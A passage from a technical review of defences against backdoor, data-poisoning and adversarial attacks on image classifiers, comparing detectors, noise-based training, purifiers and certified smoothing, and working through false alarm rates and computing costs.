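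STRIP also did poorly against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack with a hidden trigger. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that STRIP only reduced the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 62.7%.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the network to evade it. When Gao and colleagues tested such an attack, clean and triggered images had similar entropies, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. They argued that a defender would notice the tampering because the entropies of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. But *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports another such attack that left both kinds of image with nearly the same entropies as clean images had before it. Hiding the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images to 97.4%, compared with 99.1% for an attack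 that ignored STRIP, and the trigger worked 95.2% of the time instead of nearly always.

### Triggers in the frequency spectrum

A detector can also look for the trigger in the image without using the network. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* does this with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves and is also used in JPEG. A small patch strengthens the high-frequency waves because it has sharp edges, and a second picture laid over the first strengthens them because it makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

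The detector learns without seeing a real trigger. Its training set contains clean images and copies altered with white blocks, coloured blocks, Gaussian noise, shadows or a faint overlay of another picture. The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average across three image collections. A comparable detector that received the pixels instead of the waves caught between 0% and 72% on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger.

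The paper gives accuracies instead of false alarm rates, but readers can calculate those rates because half of the test images were clean. For example, an accuracy of 98.85% with a detection rate of 99.99% means that the detector passed 97.7% of clean images and raised false alarms on the other 2.3%. The ranges below cover seven triggers.

| Training images | Test images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
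|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2% |
| Road signs | Road signs | 92.6–100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Road signs | 96.2–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then 100 road signs and altered copies | Road signs | 45.7–100% | 17% |

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 (third row) flags nearly two-thirds of clean road signs, so its high detection rate on altered signs is misleading on its own. Further training on 100 clean road signs and their altered copies removed most of these false alarms, but also cut the detection rate for blended triggers from 96% to 46%.

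An attacker who knows that a defender examines fine waves can use a smooth trigger made mostly of broad waves. The paper's smooth trigger worked 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only one percentage point. A detector trained on simple blurred patterns could not find this trigger. A detector trained on the smooth trigger itself had an accuracy of 82.5% on that trigger and detected other smoothed triggers 89.4% of the time on average. With this detector in place, the attack would succeed 19.7% of the time.

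### Testing a whole network with noise

Someone who buys a trained network may want to check it for backdoors before using it. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) proposes a test that takes less than two seconds and needs no photographs. The test feeds the network images of random noise and counts how often the network gives some class a probability above 95%.

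Strong noise pushes a backdoored network's predictions towards the attacker's target class with high confidence. A clean network seldom predicts with such confidence under noise. Backdoored networks are therefore more sensitive to noise than clean ones, even though their predictions for images with the trigger are more stable. Both effects come from the network's bias towards the target class, which it already predicts for triggered images.

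The table shows the share of noise images that got a confident label. The triggers were small squares.

| Network and images | Noise strength | Clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

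For 15 more networks with a watermark as the trigger, the share was always 100%.

The noise was far stronger than in ordinary noise probing, since the square triggers changed pixel values by only 0.5 to 2. Erichson and colleagues show that weak noise leaves the average logits unchanged, as it would in a linear classifier. The logits shift towards the target class only when the noise is strong enough for the network's nonlinearity to matter.

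The large gaps in the table don't establish a false alarm rate. Erichson and colleagues tested 35 backdoored networks but only five clean ones, and they chose each noise strength after seeing where the two groups differed. A buyer with a single network of unknown origin can't make that comparison. Even with settings fixed in advance, finding no false alarms among five clean networks would be consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. They also found that a clean network responds more strongly to noise early in its training, so a poorly trained network might look backdoored. They did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

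### Adding noise during training

Noise can also stop a poisoning attack even when the poisoned images haven't been identified. Gradient matching, one such attack, relies on each altered image pushing the network's weights in a particular direction. Liu and colleagues found that the network's output varies a lot around such images, so a small additional change can disrupt this effect.

Their method adds two kinds of noise to every training image. One is "friendly" noise, which the defender calculates once for each image after a few rounds of training:

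minimise D(f(x + ε), f(x)) − λ‖ε‖₂, with ‖ε‖∞ ≤ 16/255

D measures how much the noise ε changes the class probabilities f, and λ rewards larger noise. This makes the noise as strong as possible where it barely changes those probabilities. The other kind is ordinary random noise, redrawn each time the network processes the image.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Bullseye polytope, which is related to feature collision, gathers the poisoned images around the target.

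| Attack | Training | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, 8/255 | From scratch | 50% | 0% | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Gradient matching, 16/255 | From scratch | 75% | 0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 91.7% | 31.2% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Feature collision | Transfer | 100% | 30% | 92.1% | 79.1% |
| Bullseye polytope | Transfer | 100% | 35% | 92.1% | 79.4% |

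The defence reduced accuracy by about two percentage points when training started from scratch. In transfer learning, it reduced accuracy by about 13 points, and roughly a third of the attacks still succeeded. The 0% success rate for gradient matching at 16/255 comes from 20 poisoned training sets, so the true rate could be as high as 14%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the defense's success to combining the two kinds of noise, but one of their comparisons suggests that the friendly noise may not be essential. Uniform random noise alone, at twice the usual strength, also stopped every gradient-matching attack, with an accuracy of 91.6%. Gaussian noise of the same strength stopped them too, but reduced accuracy to 89.5%.

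They also argue that an informed attacker cannot overcome the random noise because there are too many possible draws to plan for. That reasoning is weak, because informed attackers have defeated noise-probing detectors without predicting the exact noise. In Liu and colleagues' test, Sleeper Agent succeeded 21.5% of the time when the attacker ignored the defence and about 31% when the attacker took it into account. The difference is within the margin of error for 24 training sets, so the test doesn't show whether knowing the defence helps.

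### Purifying the training images

Purification can clean a whole training set before training. PureGen, a 2024 method, uses a generative model to adjust each image repeatedly until it resembles a typical clean picture. The model is either a diffusion model or an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks and adjusts the image to improve that score.

Some of the same researchers later proposed a faster method, *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025). It encodes an image as an 8 by 8 grid and replaces each entry with the nearest of 512 learned patterns. A decoder then rebuilds the picture. The method adds no noise. It works more like the colour reduction in Feature Squeezing, removing faint perturbations that don't change which pattern is nearest.

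The table compares several defences on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the images poisoned. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the accuracy on clean images. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor with a faint trigger.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46% / 89.8% |
| Friendly noise | 0% / 91.2% | 8.3% / 91.0% | 8% / 87.8% |
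| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% | 0% / 87.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

JPEG compression stopped these attacks about as well as the generative models did. The newer methods are better mainly in accuracy, where PureVQ-GAN was one to three percentage points ahead of JPEG. These results reflect the weakness of the attacks as much as the strength of the defences, because a poison that ordinary compression can remove is unlikely to survive a more elaborate purifier.

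Some of the claims for PureVQ-GAN need independent confirmation. The method describes each picture using 64 positions and 512 patterns, which takes 576 bits, or 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the rebuilt pictures are nearly lossless. Branch and colleagues also write that attackers cannot bypass the method, but they tested only fixed attacks with small perturbations. The results therefore don't apply to visible patches, which a purifier might well preserve as part of the picture.

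*ECLIPSE* (2024) applies noise and a diffusion model to clean-label poisons that lower overall accuracy, including unlearnable images. It assumes that the defender has a very small number of trustworthy images, and it trains the diffusion model on an enlarged set made from them because nearly every other image may carry the attacker's noise. Gaussian noise disrupts some of these poisons better than others, so an extra step removes what remains. The paper reports that the method outperformed ten other defences and withstood an attack that its developers designed with knowledge of the defence.

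### Training with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee against triggers if noise is added to the training data as well as the test image. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) make many copies of the training set, add different Gaussian noise to each and train a separate network on every copy. The networks then vote on each test image. If the vote is clear enough, the method guarantees, with a small chance of statistical error, that the label is the same as it would have been without the trigger patterns in the training set.

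The guarantee holds only if the patterns are small in total:

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … + ‖δᵣ‖₂²) < R

Here δ₁ to δᵣ are the changes to the r poisoned training images. If 25 images each carry a trigger with an L2 size of 0.1, the total is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. Each additional poisoned image brings the total closer to the radius R.

Weber and colleagues tested triggers with an L2 size of 0.1, using 1,000 networks for digits and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They included only triggered images that fooled an ordinary network, so that network's accuracy on them was 0%. The ranges cover one-pixel, four-pixel and faint overlay triggers.

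| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images labelled correctly | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6–41.2% | 23.1–24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 42.8–42.9% | 24.1–24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 29.9–38.6% | 9.2–15.9% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than four percentage points, but the certificates cover only tiny triggers. Turning a single pixel of a digit from black to white, as in one of Gu and colleagues' backdoors, is a change of size 1, ten times the size of the triggers in this test. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low even without the defence because Weber and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on only 0.1% of the training images. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise found that such certificates are possible in theory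 but that smoothing with added noise has limited effect against backdoors.

The guarantee also covers only the patterns, not the labels an attacker changed along with them. It compares the poisoned training set with one whose pixels are clean but whose labels are still wrong. Weber and colleagues mention separate work that uses randomised smoothing to calculate how many labels an attacker could flip without changing a given prediction.

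## False alarms, ordinary image noise and cost in use

Many detector tests use about as many attacked images as clean ones. A hospital or website would receive mostly clean images, some of them grainy, blurred or heavily compressed, so a detector could raise far more false alarms in use than its laboratory results suggest. It also has to check every image quickly enough for practical use.

### Many false alarms for each attack

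Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's radiology detector caught 94.8% of attacked scans on average, with a 3.0% false alarm rate. Suppose hospitals check 1,000,000 scans, 100 of which have been attacked. At those rates, the detector would flag about 95 attacked scans and 29,997 clean ones, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be for attacked scans.

If a is the share of images that carry an attack, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

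share of alarms that are real = aD / (aD + (1 − a)F)

The table applies this formula to three attack rates, with the detection rate fixed at 94.8%.

| Attacked images | Share of alarms that are real at 3.0% false alarms | False alarm rate that would make half the alarms real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.0095% |

Nobody knows which row fits medical images. Gradient attacks on deployed image classifiers are either rare or rarely recognised, so even the attack rate in the last row may be too high.

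A small test cannot confirm a false alarm rate of 0.0095%, which is about one false alarm in 10,500 clean images. The chest X-ray test set contained 624 images, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.16%. A detector would have to check about 31,600 clean scans without a false alarm before we could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher than 0.0095%.

An operator could reduce false alarms by raising the radiology detector's threshold above two standard deviations. If the changes that noise causes in the classifier's output on clean scans were normally distributed, a threshold of nearly four standard deviations would lower the false alarm rate to about 0.0095%. But real data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so the actual rate could be higher. A higher threshold would also miss more attacks.

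False alarms are also more common on images that are hard to classify. In a chest X-ray test with one network, the detector flagged 1.8% of the 429 clean scans that the network classified correctly with high confidence. The rate for the other 195 clean scans, calculated from the paper's counts, was about 5.4%. Liang and colleagues traced some of their detector's false alarms to ambiguous photographs. In one of their clean examples, the classifier gave "lemon" a probability of 11% and "jackfruit" 9%.

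If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 29,997 false alarms to about 900 and keep 90 of the 95 real ones. About 9% of the remaining alarms would then be real. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because a scan ambiguous enough to trigger one detector may well trigger the other.

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. The detector would narrow the search to 3% of the scans, which would contain about 95% of the attacks if the attackers didn't adapt to it. This may be worthwhile if an alarm only sends the scan to a second radiologist, especially as ambiguous scans deserve a second look anyway. Even at one minute each, though, the false alarms would take about 500 hours to review. The detector would be much less useful if every alarm stopped a car or started a security investigation.

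### Images that are noisy for innocent reasons

The 3.0% rate comes from images much like those used to set the threshold. Photos taken in dim light have more grain, which a detector may wrongly flag as an attack.

In *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021) found this problem in several detectors. They changed each pixel of clean handwritten digits by a random amount of up to 0.1, which raised the classifier's error rate only from 2.2% to 2.3%. They then used AUC to measure how well each detector's suspicion score separated the noisy digits from the untouched ones. The ideal AUC in this test is 0.5, meaning no separation, because neither group contains an attack.

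MagNet had an AUC of 0.61 for distinguishing noisy digits from untouched ones. PuVAE, a purifier that Kalaria and colleagues turned into a detector for the comparison, had 0.72, which means it rated a noisy digit as more suspicious than an untouched one 72% of the time. Their own detector had 0.52, close to chance. It rebuilds the image with a network that also receives the classifier's label. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the network rebuilds the image as a dog, which matches the input poorly. Random noise seldom changes the label, so the rebuilt image of a noisy cat still matches reasonably well.

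The method also tolerated noise on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.51, but it was much worse at detecting attacks there. Its AUC for PGD fell from 0.97 on digits to 0.78 on CIFAR-10. The noise in these tests was uniform and independent from pixel to pixel, which real camera noise often isn't.

*Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested its detector on ImageNet photographs with three kinds of noise. The detector removes an image's highest-frequency components and flags the image if the classifier's label changes. At one setting, it caught 98% of images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack and flagged no clean photographs, although the ImageNet sample was only 50 images. The table shows how often it flagged noisy photographs at the same setting. Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. The strict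 rule uses only the top label, and the lenient rule uses the top five.

| Added noise | Flagged under the strict rule | Flagged under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20.6% | 7.8% |
| Poisson | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 25.4% | 10.2% |

The test may have counted some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes as false alarms, which would make these rates too high. Under the lenient rule, 90% to 93% of noisy images passed, close to the classifier's normal top-five accuracy of 93.7%.

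In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that rounds pixel values to prime numbers using a secret key and compares the result with the network's internal features. To check that it ignores harmless damage, they used CIFAR-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur, weather effects and JPEG compression. However, they report results only for Gaussian noise, where the detector's accuracy was 96.4%. If half the images were clean, up to about 7% of the clean ones could have raised false alarms.

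In another test, the same paper counts Gaussian blur as an attack, so it treats a higher detection rate as better. The detector flagged 73% of the blurred images, compared with 24.5% for Feature Squeezing and 23.1% for MagNet. If a badly focused lens had caused similar blur, those alarms would have been false, and a detector that uses only the image may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on four image collections. The table lists three of them, giving each one's average detection rate for white-box attacks and then its false alarm rate. The NSS detector uses the statistical regularities of natural scenes. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small, varied photographs.

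| Detector | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 77.2% / 0% | 54.2% / 0.5% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 44.8% / 21.9% |
| Feature Squeezing | 94.6% / 5.3% | 35.1% / 5.1% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
| MagNet, without its repair step | 78.7% / 0.2% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute NSS's false alarms on Tiny-ImageNet to the many noisy images in that collection. The other two detectors have steady false alarm rates largely because the researchers set each threshold using clean images from the collection being tested. Those thresholds might not suit images from a different source. MagNet's low false alarm rate on Tiny-ImageNet is also of little value, since MagNet caught hardly any attacks there.

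A detector can raise more false alarms on varied photographs for reasons other than added noise. *CausAdv* (2024) reports that its detector, which doesn't add noise, flagged 29.8% of clean ImageNet images but only 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The paper attributes the difference to ImageNet having more classes and greater visual complexity.

The clearest evidence on compression is still the deepfake study described earlier, in which heavy compression caused most of the false alarms. None of these studies isolates the effect of low light or a new camera. In the radiology study, the false alarm rate averaged 3.7% for retinal photographs from three different cameras and 2.1% for brain scans taken under more consistent conditions. But the two collections differ in many other ways, and the study did not set the threshold on some cameras and test it on another.

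Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-C. Developers can also include noisy images among the clean examples when they train a detector, as Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest for NSS. Noise probing also depends on the classifier. Yu and colleagues attribute their CIFAR-10 network's poor tolerance of noise partly to a lack of varied training images.

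### Computing time

Noise probing has to run the classifier several times for each image, and the number of runs varies greatly. The counts in the table include the original image and its altered copies. The smoothing figures come from Cohen and colleagues.

| Method | Classifier runs per image | Reported time per image |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature-Filter* | 2 | 0.003 s for CIFAR-10, 0.035 s for ImageNet |
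| Radiology detector | 9 | Not reported |
| Log-odds test, as repeated by Hosseini and colleagues | 257 per noise strength | Not reported |
| Smoothing, label only | 100 | 0.15 s for ImageNet |
| Smoothing, with certificate | 100,100 | 110 s for ImageNet |

Certifying a million photographs one after another, at 110 seconds each, would take about three and a half years. *Feature-Filter*, at 0.035 seconds each, could check them in just under ten hours. It processes about 28 photographs a second, which is slightly too slow for video recorded at 30 frames a second.

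The times were measured on different computers, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. On CIFAR-10, Kaul and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds per image for Feature Squeezing, 0.012 for MagNet and 0.120 for their own detector. Kalaria and colleagues' method took 0.17 seconds per image, compared with 2.8 seconds for Defense-GAN, which has to solve a separate optimisation problem to rebuild each picture. They tested Defense-GAN on only 1,000 of the 10,000 digits because it was so slow.

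More runs don't always lengthen the delay proportionally, because a graphics processor can handle many noisy copies at once, but the operator still has to pay for the extra computing. Detectors that don't wait for the classifier can add less delay. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that NSS adds none, because it can extract its statistics while the classifier is working. They also cite a detector that checks every layer of the network and adds up to 28% to the running time on one ImageNet network.

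Detection can take more computation than the attacks themselves, because a hospital has to check every image while an attacker has to process only a few. In the example above, 100 attacks of 20 steps each would take 2,000 gradient calculations. Checking a million scans would take nine million classifier runs, eight million of them for the noisy copies. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that their detector takes less computation than an iterative attack because it needs only predictions and the attack needs gradients, which is plausible for a single image.

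### Evidence from products and services

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that almost 30% of US hospitals used AI in imaging in 2023. They claim only "potential for real-world deployment" for their own detector, which they tested on public image collections. Roth and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Kalaria and colleagues also tested on standard research collections. None of these papers documents a detector running in a product or public service, so they don't show how many false alarms one would raise over months of ordinary use.

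Their silence doesn't show that nobody uses such a detector, or that the methods would fail in practice. A company might add noise to images or compare filtered copies without publishing anything about it, and it would have a good reason to keep quiet, since noise-based detectors have done much worse against attackers who know about them. Another company may decide against a detector because it has seen no attacks, cannot afford to review the alarms, or already checks uncertain images by hand.
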